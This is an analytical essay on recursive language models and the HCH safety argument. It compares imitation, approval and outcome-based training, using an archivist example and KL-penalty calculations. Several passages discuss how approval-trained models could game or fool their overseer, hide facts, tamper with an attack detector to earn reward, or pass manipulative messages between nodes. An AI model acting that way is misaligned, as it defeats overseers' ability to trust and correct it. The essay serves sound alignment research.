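# Training recursive language models on outcomes, and whether the safety argument for HCH survives it

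## Recursive language models and the tree of humans they were meant to copy

A recursive language model answers a long or difficult request by splitting it into smaller tasks and handing these to fresh copies of itself, which may split their tasks further. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) named this design, which was meant to solve a practical problem. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and its answers get worse well before the window is full. A tree of calls lets each copy read only a short piece.

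The idea of a tree of copies is older and began as a safety proposal. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described HCH, an imaginary arrangement in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves. The hope was that an AI system that learned to imitate such a tree might become far more capable than any one human, while each step of its reasoning remained one a human would take. Zhang and colleagues do not cite this work (though they do cite a 2021 paper on summarizing books piece by piece, which Christiano co-wrote), so the two ideas are alike more in structure than in origin. The resemblance matters because developers have begun to train recursive models with a method the older proposal did not use. They reward the model for correct answers and let it find its own way to divide the work.

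Each call to the model is a node in such a tree. The root node receives the user's request. A parent node creates child nodes by delegating subtasks to them. A subcall is a request to a child together with the child's answer. The decomposition is the choice of which subtasks to create and how to combine their answers.

### A person consulting copies of herself

Suppose someone asks an archivist whether a railway company knew that a bridge was weak before it fell. The only evidence is an archive of 40,000 letters, and she has fifteen minutes, which is too little time to read them. But she can ask as many helpers as she likes. Each helper is an exact copy of her with a separate fifteen minutes to work, and we assume that each reply reaches her instantly.

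The archivist sorts the letters by date into ten batches, gives each batch to a copy, and asks whether any letter mentions a fault in the bridge and, if so, who wrote it and who received it. A copy with 4,000 letters has too many to read, so she divides them among twenty more copies, each of whom divides her 200 letters among ten. Each copy at the bottom reads twenty letters and reports what she found. The copies above them summarize the reports they receive and pass the summaries up, until the archivist has ten short answers. If two of them disagree about a date, she can send down another question before she replies.

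HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH" and is defined in terms of itself. HCH's answer to a question is the answer that a person would give if she could put her own questions to HCH. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a non-profit that studied how to divide up reasoning, adds a budget to this definition. A procedure solves a task with at most *n* calls to a worker who has fifteen minutes, and each node passes part of its remaining budget to the helpers it consults. HCH is the case in which *n* has no limit. Ought also dealt with a practical problem that arises in the archive story, where the archivist has to hand over 4,000 letters that she has not read. She passes a pointer, a label that stands for the letters, and whoever receives it may open it, open part of it, or pass it on unopened.

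The arrangement has weaknesses even in theory. Splitting a question badly near the root can spoil all the work beneath it. Ought also worried that the tree as a whole might go wrong even if every person in it acts sensibly on what she sees, because nobody sees all of it.

### Amplification and distillation

Nobody can hire copies of a person, and the tree in the definition has no bottom. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed to approach it by training, with a method they named iterated amplification. It starts from a human expert H and a model X that at first gives random answers. Four processes then run side by side:

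1. H receives a question and writes a subquestion, which X answers. After a fixed number of such exchanges, H writes a final answer.
2. A second model learns from these records to predict H's moves, meaning which subquestion to ask next and how to combine the replies. This spares H from attending to every question.
3. The predictor, with X as its helper, answers a large supply of new questions.
4. X trains on the resulting pairs of question and answer until it can give directly the answer that took the larger system several calls.

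Early on X is useless and H works alone, so X learns the simple answers that H can give unaided. H can then use X for those and answer slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer next. In *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra gave the two steps of this cycle their usual names, amplification and distillation. In amplification, a person makes many calls to the model, and together they form a stronger but slower system. In distillation, a new model learns to reproduce that system's output quickly. Cotra compared the cycle to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program whose network learned to predict the moves chosen by a long search that the same network guided.

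The number of simulated people roughly doubles with each round of training. If the person consults the model twice per question and every round of imitation is perfect, the first model stands in for one human, the second for three (a human with two such helpers), the third for seven, and the *n*th for 2ⁿ − 1. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) uses the term "imitative amplification" for this version, in which the model copies the amplified system's answers, and identifies its limit as HCH. Reaching that limit would take infinite data, model size and training time, so any system a laboratory could build would only approximate HCH, and how closely is unknown.

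Two features of the 2018 method matter when comparing it with present systems. First, the trained X is not a tree. Christiano and colleagues used the decomposition only to produce training data, and they expected that X might reach its answers in a quite different way. Second, the training loop has no outside score, so only the way H combines the replies determines what counts as a good answer. In their example of comparing two designs for a transit system, H has to weigh costs against benefits and decide which risks are acceptable, and X is supposed to learn those value judgments along with the skill.

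### What happens when a recursive language model runs

Zhang and colleagues' system would treat the archive as one text of perhaps ten million tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-5, one of the models they used, has a context window of 272,000 tokens, so the text never enters the root's context. The software stores it as a variable in a Python session that stays open while the model works. The root receives only a short notice of how long the text is, how it begins and how to access parts of it.

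The root then writes code, which the session runs. For the archive, the code might split the text at each change of year, send each piece to a new model call with the question about faults, and save the replies in a list. The root gets back another short notice, with the length and opening words of whatever the code printed. It can then print particular answers, make further calls, or put a final answer into a reserved variable, which ends the loop and sends the contents to the user. The variable serves the same purpose as Ought's pointer, since it lets a node pass on a text it has never read.

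The phrase "copies of itself" is only loosely accurate here. By default, only the root model can delegate, and its subcalls are ordinary single model calls, though Zhang and colleagues also tried recursion up to three levels deep. When GPT-5 was the root, the cheaper GPT-5-mini answered the subcalls.

Other work stays closer to the idea. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, use the same weights (the adjustable numbers that fix a model's behaviour) at every node. Each child starts with only its subproblem in context and returns only its answer to the parent. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) gives the formal definition, in which the model outputs reserved markers to open a call and return its answer. It also proves that any computable problem has a recursive decomposition whose subtasks each need exponentially less active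 text than one unbroken chain of reasoning. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, give the model a function that launches a new copy on whatever goal the parent writes. The copies can work at the same time and launch copies of their own. One trained model that can fill every node in this way is a recursive policy.

### Learning from examples and learning from scores

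A developer can train such a model in two main ways. The first is supervised imitation, which needs examples of the wanted behaviour. For each token in the examples, the training program gives the model the preceding text and adjusts the weights to make the actual token more probable. Distillation in the 2018 experiments worked this way.

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score behaviour. The model being trained, called the policy, makes an attempt and receives a number, called the reward. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. An outcome reward depends only on whether the result is right, for example whether an answer matches a known one or a program passes its tests.

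Most methods for language models follow a policy gradient. For any attempt there is a direction in which a small change of the weights makes that attempt more probable, and the method moves the weights along it by an amount proportional to

reward − baseline.

The baseline is an estimate of how well the policy usually does on this question. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes a common choice, the average reward of the other attempts at the same question. Suppose one of four attempts at the bridge question is right (reward 1) and the other three are wrong (reward 0). The right attempt has a baseline of 0 and gets a push of +1. Each wrong attempt has a baseline of 1/3 and gets a push of −1/3. Subtracting the baseline makes the updates much less noisy without changing their average.

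In the simplest version, training weights every token of an attempt by the same number. If the attempt is a whole tree, a correct final answer makes both the way the root divided the archive and the wording of its questions to the helpers more probable. Developers can also score nodes separately. Gandhi and colleagues do so where they can check or judge a subtask, and otherwise use the root's success in place of the child's.

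The last part of the training objective is a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective as the reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, often the model before reinforcement learning began. The estimated penalty for each token is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its new probability and its old one, so a token that training has made four times as likely adds a penalty of about 1.4β. Without this penalty, a policy trained only on a learned reward may come to exploit the errors in that reward. The penalty is also the only term in the objective that favours the phrasing and habits of the starting model, which come largely from human text. In practice it can be weak. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports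 a β of 0.001 for a model trained by reinforcement learning with no supervised fine-tuning first, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two later projects that dropped the penalty.

### Who divides the work

In HCH a person chooses every split, but in the experiments that Christiano and colleagues ran, a rule written by a programmer stood in for that person. The five tasks were small algorithmic puzzles, such as finding where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle. For that puzzle, the rule was to apply the shuffle 2*k* times by applying it *k* times and then *k* times again. X learned the tasks almost as fast as a model trained on correct answers. The rule supplied between 6,000 and 24,000 decompositions per task, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples.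 This is encouraging about how much human input the method would need, but as Christiano and colleagues said, the experiments did not test whether people can break up messy real tasks.

A recursive language model without special training decides for itself how to split a task, though its instructions guide it heavily. Zhang and colleagues' prompt contains sample code that cuts a text into chunks, asks one question about each, and makes a final call on the collected answers. Adding worked examples improved both the first split and the final score, even when the examples were unrelated to the task. One model, Qwen3-Coder, launched thousands of subcalls for basic tasks unless the prompt included an extra warning.

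They also trained a small model, RLM-Qwen3-8B, to copy Qwen3-Coder, a model about sixty times larger. They started with 2,250 recorded runs and removed those that scored zero or ended after a single turn. They then trained only on the root model's outputs in the remaining 1,072. The small model therefore learned to decompose tasks from a larger model's examples, lightly filtered by result, rather than from human demonstrations.

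In a separate run, they used reinforcement learning on checkable answers, with four attempts per example and no demonstrations to copy. Here, as in Gandhi and colleagues' training, reward ultimately determines how the model divides the work. The first split may come from the prompt, but training strengthens whichever splits are followed by high scores.

Christiano and colleagues saw this possibility in 2018. They wrote that with an external measure of quality, a human would not need to propose the decomposition, and an AI could search for whatever worked best. They kept the human because they cared about tasks that have no such measure. Hubinger's hope for the safety of HCH also depends on people, because it rests on the limit of HCH consisting entirely of humans, whose conduct others can control. A recursive policy that learns from outcomes has the same tree structure, but its behavior at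 each branch comes from training on results rather than from copying people. This raises the question of whether the argument for trusting a tree of humans still applies.

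## The safety argument for imitation and for approval

The argument for trusting a tree of humans starts from what training would produce if it worked perfectly. Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how far a model's outputs fall short of what the developer asked for. Hubinger divides the safety of this process into two parts. Outer alignment is about whether we would like a model that tried to minimize the chosen loss. Inner alignment is about whether training would produce that model rather than one with a different aim that also scores well.

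He calls a loss "outer aligned at optimum" if every model that reaches the lowest possible loss is at least trying to do what we want. The definition covers every such model because several can tie for the lowest loss, and training might find any of them. A model that is trying to do what we want can still make honest mistakes, so even a perfect imitation of the archivist's tree could overlook a letter.

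No real training run reaches the optimum, but Hubinger cares about it because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal when it is optimized hard. A loss may seem to work for today's models but fail when stronger models reduce it further. If only safe models can reach the lowest possible loss, optimizing harder is less risky. Training can still go wrong before the optimum, for example if a partly trained model has a different aim and conceals it.

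One critic objected that no loss can meet this definition. Any optimal model could be changed to break into the computer it runs on before giving the same answer, and a loss that depends only on answers would be the same for both models. Hubinger replied that he would count every channel through which a model can act as part of its output. This answers the objection, but the guarantee then applies to a broader loss than the text comparison a developer would actually compute.

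### Where each kind of training leads

Hubinger writes Amp(M) for the amplified system, a human H with access to a model M. Imitative amplification trains M to copy that system's answers, while approval-based amplification trains M to give the answer that Amp(M) rates highest, so the two have different optima.

A perfect imitator satisfies, for every question Q,

M(Q) = Amp(M)(Q).

The right-hand side contains M again, so we can replace it with what it equals. M answers as a human consulting M would, so it answers as a human consulting a human consulting M would, and so on. Repeating this forever gives a tree made up only of humans, which is HCH. People can therefore reason about the end point of training before they train anything. Hubinger hopes that all the pressure towards particular outcomes then comes from the humans, and not, for instance, from ideas that spread through the tree merely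 because they are good at spreading.

For approval, number the models in the order of training. The newest one satisfies

Mₜ(Q) = the answer that H, consulting Mₜ₋₁, rates highest.

Here Mₜ₋₁ is also an approval maximiser, giving the answers that H rated highest when consulting Mₜ₋₂. Unrolling this produces a tree in which humans alternate with approval maximisers, each maximising the approval of a different subtree. The human who does the rating gets her help from approval maximisers rather than from other humans, so the limit is not necessarily the answer that HCH would like best.

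Suppose the archivist rates answers about whether a batch of 4,000 letters mentions a fault in the bridge. A reply that names a plausible engineer and a date may please her more than an honest "the letters are unclear". She can ask helpers to check it, but they had the same kind of training and may have learned to produce checks that satisfy her. Hubinger thinks it very likely that models can game human approval, since people do this to each other all the time. He adds that approval training directly rewards M for fooling H, which might make M more inclined to hide facts or obscure its own workings. He objects that nobody can guarantee the mixed tree is safe, because nobody knows how arbitrary approval maximisers would behave in it, though he does not show that it must go wrong.

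Approval can lead back to HCH if the human writes her own answer before seeing the model's, then scores how close the model's answer comes to hers. Hubinger doubts that this solves the problem, because the human still has to read the model's answer, and reading it may change how she thinks about the score.

He also sees an advantage in training on approval. People often recognise a good idea that they could not have produced, so a model trained on approval might contribute arguments that no human in HCH would think of. It might also contribute arguments that only sound good. If those arguments fail quickly in practice, users will notice, but if they take years to fail, approval training will look better than it is.

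### Letting the overseer do the foresight

In 2014 Christiano described an "approval-directed" agent, Arthur, overseen by a human, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, Arthur makes the moves that Hugh would think are good, whether or not they win. Christiano's case for approval does not depend on knowing the optimum.

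An action must look good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the decisions can be no better than the weaker of the two could make. But Arthur never has to pursue a result in the world. Hugh does any thinking about distant consequences, when he rates one action above another because he expects it to turn out better. Christiano expected such a system to fail gently. If Hugh is tired and rates carelessly, Arthur behaves carelessly, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake from anyone who might correct it. Hugh needs to be somewhat more capable than Arthur, but not wise enough to judge the whole future, and the two can improve together through amplification.

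Arthur may risk a disaster if Hugh's ratings show only which action is best. Suppose Arthur can drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses. Hugh's ratings have to reflect how much worse a collapse is than a detour.

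Defenders of myopic training, which gives a step no credit for its effects on later steps, argue that a small error in a reward for results can favour disastrous behaviour, while a small error in the rating of a single action rarely does. They point to a boat-racing program that learned to go in circles because circling scored well. A person rating each action would not have approved of this.

Critics reply that the supervisor's foresight can bring the danger back. If she rates each action by how many berries she expects it to yield, her ratings create the same incentives as a reward for berries. If she instead watches a whole sequence of actions before rating any of them, and the actions manipulate her into liking the outcome, she will rate them all highly, and training will strengthen them just as a reward at the end would have. Defenders answer that she would disapprove of a plan to seize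 power for the sake of berries, but this holds only if she can recognise such a plan. Both sides broadly agreed that their main dispute was whether people can rate an action in any way other than by estimating how good its consequences are. The defenders expected that they could, provided the supervisor is more intelligent than the agent. The critics had mostly assumed such a supervisor too, and thought the answer would depend on what happens during amplification. Researchers have since tested myopic approval in small experiments.

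Steven Byrnes, who studies AI designs modelled on the brain, considers iterated amplification a dead end. But *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes, 2026) tries to keep the idea of approval without amplification, using an analogy from Abram Demski. An agent that maximises the output of a scoring function may edit the function, but an agent that scores its plans with its current function will reject a plan to edit it, because that plan scores badly. Similarly, if the human as she is now evaluates each plan before anyone carries it out, she will give "brainwash the human" a low rating.

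Byrnes also names two problems with this. An AI would need billions or trillions of such evaluations, so a learned stand-in has to replace the human, and its judgments may differ from hers. And if the AI is inventing new technology, neither she nor an imitation of her will understand the plans. He thinks human pride shows that the arrangement can exist in a capable mind: someone who admires an honest friend may refuse to deceive that friend, even if the deceit would win the friend's praise. He says he does not know whether this leads to a safe design.

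### Why Christiano and Ought moved from imitation to approval

By 2019 Ought had shifted its experiments from splitting up the work of producing answers to splitting up the work of evaluating them. In one set-up, experts read a Wikipedia article and answered questions about it. A judge could not read the article but could check whether a quotation came from it. Training a model on such judgments requires reinforcement learning, whereas the earlier plan could use imitation.

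Wei Dai, a persistent critic of the programme, gave some of the reasons for the change in his summary of an email exchange with Hubinger, Christiano and William Saunders. Christiano's main worry was that each round of amplification would make the overseer stronger, until the model being trained could no longer reproduce what the overseer did. Training the model to come "as close as possible" would then have unclear results, unless someone could say what closeness should mean.

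Christiano's essay *Against mimicry* gives an example of how imitation can go wrong. A human stacks blocks in three seconds in 95% of trials and knocks the pile over in the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the human does. If the robot always stacks the blocks, it never matches the human's behavior, whereas if it always knocks them over, it matches in 5% of trials. The best imitation by this measure, and by several other natural ones, is therefore to fail every time. The human wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, but the demonstrations never include slow stacking.

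The same could happen with text. An archivist with hundreds of helpers might write an analysis that her model cannot reproduce, and the closest copy it can produce might keep her confident tone but lose the finding. A rating avoids this because it ranks answers the model can give. Dai suggested keeping imitation but having the overseer simplify its demonstrations, as a teacher does for a child. The overseer would raise the difficulty until the model stopped learning, then lower it. He reported no answer to this suggestion.

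Christiano's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* argues more generally that approval suits weak reasoners, which are unlikely to fool the user, while imitation suits very powerful ones, which can copy the user successfully. But practical systems will probably be very strong in some respects and weaker than humans in others, so a system could be too weak to imitate the user and still strong enough to deceive them.

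Saunders gave Dai the more practical reason that experiments with people are easier to run under approval. He still leaned towards imitation wherever it would work. He thought approval training could be outer aligned, but told Dai that he still needed to give a fuller argument. So the move to approval rested on a demonstrated weakness of imitation, and the safety case for approval was left for later.

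### Can imitated humans run searches?

Saunders had compared the two methods in detail earlier that year. Posting as William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, he considered a current model M₁, an amplified overseer M₂ built from copies of it, and a question with some set of possible answers. He described two ways to update the model:

1. In what he called the imitation update, start with M₁'s answer and draw other candidates from the set. Ask M₂ how good each one is, keep the best, and train the model to give that answer.
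2. In the reinforcement learning update, let M₁ propose an answer, ask M₂ how good it is, and make the answer more probable in proportion to its score.

With unlimited computation and perfect distillation, imitation and reinforcement learning both converge on the answer that M₂ rates highest. Saunders concluded that reinforcement learning does not radically change what amplification can do. In practice, he expected imitation to learn faster from good human examples and to surprise people less. He expected reinforcement learning to do better where the examples were poor or hard to reproduce.

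Dai and Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, objected in the comments that the first update is not imitation, because replacing M₂'s rating with any other reward would give an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Shah said that to imitate M₂, one should ask it the question itself many times and train the model on its answers. Dai added that, for safety, M₂ might deliberately search through only a few candidates, and a faithful imitator would do the same. Hubinger later agreed with them and classed both of Saunders's updates as approval-based.

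Saunders replied that he meant an imitated human who may do anything she likes. She could decide to search through every possible answer and return the one her helpers rate highest, and a perfect imitator would then do the same. So without further restrictions, imitation belongs in the same class as approval. One can instruct the humans to make only limited searches, but somebody has to work out which limited searches are safe and whether the system remains capable under that rule.

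I find no good answer to this in the exchange, and it changes what Hubinger's argument establishes.

The optimum under imitation is still a tree of humans. But if those humans run unlimited searches for the highest-rated answer, the tree contains the same kind of approval maximiser that made the approval-trained tree hard to trust.

Dai argued that such searches are dangerous because, if M₂ has any flaw that makes it overrate a bad answer, long training will eventually sample an answer that triggers the flaw and then make that answer more common. Saunders agreed, and said that imitation had the same problem. He hoped that M₂ could spend more effort on checking as the number of samples grew, or could reject many good answers to avoid accepting a bad one, but he said that neither had been achieved yet. Dai saw one real difference between the methods. A human who chooses to search knows the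 situation and can decide how many candidates to try and which to avoid, while a training algorithm searches blindly under rules that its designer fixed in advance.

In all these schemes, each answer gets its own training signal. Shah asked why reinforcement learning was needed if the overseer rates each answer immediately. Christiano explained that the model produces an answer one word at a time, so the algorithm still has to turn a single rating into changes for many words. But unlike a reward for the root's final answer, that rating does not depend on what happens later elsewhere in the tree.

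### Better splits than a human would make

In a later discussion, Saunders raised the doubt that matters most for recursive language models. He thought imitation is probably safer than approval for problems it can solve without search. But he suspected that many problems require searching for whatever the overseer rates highest, and he gave decomposition as an example. He was not sure how imitation could find better ways to split up problems than humans use, unless it used approval to search for them.

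The archivist sorts her letters by date, though sorting by correspondent might work much better. A model that imitates her will also sort by date. She could ask her helpers how to divide the letters, and imitation would then include whatever they worked out, which may be enough for some improvement. But finding a better split that nobody in the tree would think of requires trying many splits and keeping those that score well. The score can come from an overseer who judges the split or from a check on the final answer.

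Saunders's 2019 post presents it as an attraction of approval that a system trained this way could learn to decompose problems better than the original humans. He also warns that a long series of updates might make the system behave very differently from them, and suggests limiting how far it can move. Both the improvement and the risk arise because the system can depart from what humans demonstrated. If a decomposition is better than every human one, no human has demonstrated it, so the assurance that each step is one a human would take does not apply to it.

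Saunders offered this as a worry, without a proof or experiment, and humans may get further than he feared by thinking harder about how to split a task. If he is right, the safety argument for imitation applies only to tasks that human ways of dividing work can handle. Developers train recursive models by reinforcement learning largely to get beyond those tasks.

### Objections to the tree of humans

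The argument so far assumes that HCH itself would be safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, disputed this in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies. Like Ought, he thought that a system made of good parts is not necessarily good. If kind people carry out the steps of a computer program by hand, and none of them understands it, their kindness doesn't affect what the program does.

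His test case was a group of people who know only arithmetic and live for one day, long enough to learn some algebra. He could not see how they would invent Hessian-free optimization, an advanced method for training neural networks, unless they were blindly running a smarter program. Christiano agreed that a system of aligned parts can be unaligned. He hoped that misalignment needs a cause, some process that selects for bad behaviour, and that one could combine well-behaved agents without adding such a process. He thought the rest of the disagreement was about how far people can break up intellectual work, and that experiments could settle it. He hoped for good demonstrations within one or two years. Two years later, he told a reader who asked that progress had been reasonable but much slower than he had hoped.

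The length of each person's shift may be decisive. One commenter on Yudkowsky's piece thought 100,000 scientists working for a week each could plausibly replace one scientist working for a year. But he doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could replace one with a week, unless they acted as "human transistors". Ought's workers had fifteen minutes. Christiano answered that many people could each handle part of an idea. He added that the group could imitate a flash of insight by searching through many candidate ideas, if it could evaluate them securely. This is a reasonable answer to the doubt about capability, but it brings back the search for approval that Hubinger's argument was meant to avoid.

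Dai raised a related difficulty, which Christiano called a tight impossibility argument. Some skills exist only as habits in a trained brain, and a person can use them only when she sees the kind of input she trained on. If the scheme cuts every task into tiny pieces, she never sees that input and the skill is lost. Christiano accepted this but replied that the tree could relearn the skill from data, and that the real issue was whether it could reach any level of ability this way.

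The pieces were kept this small for security. A person who reads long messages might come across one that corrupts her, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat, and might pass it on to the others. Such attacks are harder when each person sees very little. But Dai argued that people who see so little can do complex work only by running programs they don't understand. Hubinger preferred to let them see more and instruct them not to run arbitrary programs. He conceded that this might make HCH less capable, but thought careful instructions were more likely to leave it weak than unsafe. Dai answered that safety is then trivial, since one could tell the humans to answer only simple arithmetic questions. Hubinger accepted that calling HCH safe means little without specifying how capable it is.

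Yudkowsky was more impressed by imitation than by the tree. It is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as use the computer's memory to send out radio signals. A perfect copy of a decent person would avoid this problem, because its output would have exactly the same properties as that person's. The safety of an imperfect copy depends on how it differs from the original. A copy of Christiano that was slightly less intelligent but otherwise the same would still be fairly trustworthy, while one that merely passed for him in conversation could have any harmful feature that people fail to notice. Yudkowsky also thought that exact imitation was harder to build than superior ability. For example, a Go program that plays indistinguishably from a particular master is harder to build than one that beats him.

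Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was not realistic and said he relied instead on an overseer smarter than the model, with enough insight into the model's reasoning to notice harmful side effects, and on separate methods for preventing rare disasters. He called the first of these "informed oversight". The overseer needs this insight because good and bad behavior can look the same from outside. For example, if an agent guarding a computer network is rewarded whenever no attack is visible, it can earn the reward by stopping attacks or by tampering with the detector, and an overseer who knows less than the agent may be unable to tell which it did.

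Cohen and Hutter (2025) have more confidence in imperfect copies. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, they examine six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would threaten human survival, including one each from Christiano and Hubinger, and reject them all. They start from the premise that such training aims to make the system indistinguishable from a human, which is a safe target, so anyone who predicts catastrophe must explain carefully how it would happen. Their argument supports the safety of imitating humans, but not the safety of a model that has learned by search to do what no human would.

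### Four conditions

None of these writers sets out everything that the safety argument needs in one list. The following grouping is this report's own, drawn from the arguments above:

1. Developers know the target of training, meaning that they can describe what a perfectly trained model would be. This comes from Hubinger's comparison of the two trees.
2. Training judges each step on its merits and not by its later results. This comes from Christiano's approval-directed agents and the dispute over myopic training.
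3. The overseer is stronger than the model it judges, and knows what the model knows. This comes from Christiano's replies to Yudkowsky.
4. Messages between nodes mean what they say, with no hidden content and nothing designed to manipulate the reader. This comes from Yudkowsky's Rubik's cube and from the worry about corrupting messages.

The safety argument for imitation depends most on the target being known. Imitation meets the condition about merits almost automatically, because the loss compares an answer only with a demonstration and ignores its later effects. But the trained model must also choose its answers on their merits. Hubinger notes that a model that cared about later results might give simpler, less useful answers to make the human consulting it easier to predict. An accurate copy sends plain messages because it writes what a human would write, but this becomes less certain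 as the copy becomes less accurate. Imitation does not need a stronger overseer to define the right answer, though Hubinger wants one to inspect the trained model for hidden aims. The amplified system is at least as strong as anything the model learned to copy, but the model could overtake it by finding a more efficient way to do the same work.

Approval training has no known target to fall back on if one of the other three conditions fails, so it needs all three to hold fully. The overseer must rate steps before their results can influence her, and she must be hard to fool on every rating. She also relies on her helpers' messages to judge the steps, so a misleading message can distort the training signal as well as the answer.

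## What a reward for the final answer selects

Imitation and approval both give every step its own training signal, while a reward for the final answer gives one signal to the whole tree. Let *a* be whatever a node writes, whether a question to a child, a summary, or an answer to its parent. The policy assigns *a* a probability π(*a*), which depends on what the node has read, and ∇ log π(*a*) is the change of weights that makes *a* more probable. The three kinds of training then look like this:

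| Training | What it maximises | Push on the text of one node |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | the sum over nodes of log π(*h*), where *h* is what a human wrote in that position | 1 × ∇ log π(*h*) |
| Approval | the average total of the ratings *S* that an amplified overseer gives to each node's text | (*S* − baseline) × ∇ log π(*a*) |
| Outcome | the average of *R*, which is 1 if the root's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong | (*R* − baseline) × ∇ log π(*a*), with the same *R* for every node |

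Under outcome training, the checker reads only the root's answer, and nobody needs an opinion about anything else in the tree.

Gandhi and colleagues add up such pushes over every node in a batch of trees. In one comparison, the version that gave each node the root's reward, as in the last row, solved 79% of the test tasks, compared with 89% when they scored each node separately.

### One number for 2,211 nodes

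The archivist's tree has 2,211 nodes: herself, ten copies below her, 200 below them and 2,000 at the bottom. If one of four such trees reaches the right answer, everything in it gets a push of +1, as the one right attempt at the bridge question did. That includes a report with a wrong date that the parent ignored, and a rumour that a helper passed on as fact and turned out to be true. In each of the other three trees, one careless summary near the root may have spoiled the answer, yet the accurate reports beneath it get the same push of −1/3 as the summary.

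Over many trees, most of these accidents cancel out. In the simplest case, where a node chooses among a few possible messages, the average push on a message is proportional to

π(*a*) × (success rate when the node writes *a* − overall success rate).

On average, training therefore neither encourages nor discourages a report that never affects the answer, and it makes reports that harm the answer rarer. *AT²PO* (2026) points out that a single final reward obscures what each action contributed, which makes the learning signal weak and slow. But in the long run, training tends to favour any message that raises the success rate, given how the other nodes behave, whatever a human reader would think of it.

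The other nodes' behaviour matters because parents and helpers are rewarded for the same final answer and trained together. Suppose helpers start to write "certain" whenever they find any hint of a fault, while parents start to read "certain" as "worth a second look". Trees that combine these behaviours do well, so training strengthens both. An overseer who rated the helper's report by itself would give it a lower rating for overstatement.

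Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) designed the training method in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* to avoid a version of this problem. In their system, a parent writes success criteria for each subtask, and the same model later scores the child's work against them. They reasoned that if the task reward trained both the criteria and the work, the two could adapt to each other and the scores would rise without real improvement. So they train the criteria against an outside check of whether the subtask succeeded.

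They also note that a score for each subtask cannot show whether it was the right subtask to create, since a child may perfectly complete a subtask that its parent should never have delegated. They therefore credit each delegation with the share of the tree's leaf nodes beneath it, but only if the root succeeds. So the root's result still determines which splits training favours.

A helper trained on approval may gain by fooling its judge. A shared reward for the final answer removes this danger, because a helper that misleads its parent into a wrong answer gets the same low score as the parent. Training therefore favours messages that inform the other nodes, but the reward does not depend on whether they inform a person reading the record.

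### Two ways to split the archive

How far the policy moves from human habits depends partly on the penalty for diverging from the starting model. Suppose the policy can divide the letters in two ways. It can split them by date, as a person might, which has a starting probability of 0.9 and leads to a right answer 60% of the time. Or it can split them by a mixture of length, postmark and opening words that no archivist would choose, which has a starting probability of 0.1 and leads to a right answer 80% of the time.

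At the optimum for a penalty of weight β, moving a little probability from one split to the other must leave the average reward minus the penalty unchanged. This requires

success rate − β log(final probability / starting probability)

to be equal for both splits, so the final probability of each is proportional to

starting probability × exp(success rate / β).

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this for any finite set of actions, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that this form is the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics. Here the odds start at nine to one against the unfamiliar split, and optimal training multiplies the odds in its favour by exp(0.2/β).

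| β | Factor exp(0.2/β) | Final share of the unfamiliar split | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | – | 10% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 45% | 69% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 86% | 77% |
| 0.02 | 22,026 | over 99.9% | 80% |

The two splits are equally likely when β is about 0.09. With β at 0.001, the value reported for DeepSeek-R1, the human-like split would have a probability of less than 1 in 10⁸⁵. This comparison is rough because developers scale rewards and penalties differently.

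Some developers also periodically replace the reference model with the newly trained one and continue training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that, if each round reaches its optimum, *k* rounds have the same effect as dividing β by *k*. With β at 0.1, the unfamiliar split would reach 45% after one round, 86% after two and over 99.9% after five. The penalty would still look equally strong in every round.

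If both splits succeed equally often, the exponential factors cancel and the optimum stays at 90% and 10% for any positive β. Without the penalty, every mixture of the two scores the same. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes the general problem. A right-or-wrong reward gives the same top score to every policy that is always right, including one that repeats a single answer and one that keeps the starting model's full variety. Since training uses a limited number of attempts, chance can shift the proportions either way, and only the penalty moves them back toward the starting split. Much of what people care about may have no effect on the reward, such as whether a helper mentions a doubt that does not change the answer.

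Outcome reward can also preserve human habits. If the split by date succeeds 80% of the time and the unfamiliar one 60%, the probability of the unfamiliar split falls from 10% to 1.5% with β at 0.1, and to 0.2% with β at 0.05. This happens without a human inspecting any step, but only as long as the human way scores better.

### How much the example proves

The formula treats the success rates as fixed, which is reasonable if the policy cannot foresee or repair the failures. In some archives, for instance, splitting by date might separate two letters that can only be understood together. But if every failure comes from the policy's own later choices, such as careless wording, training can correct them under either split.

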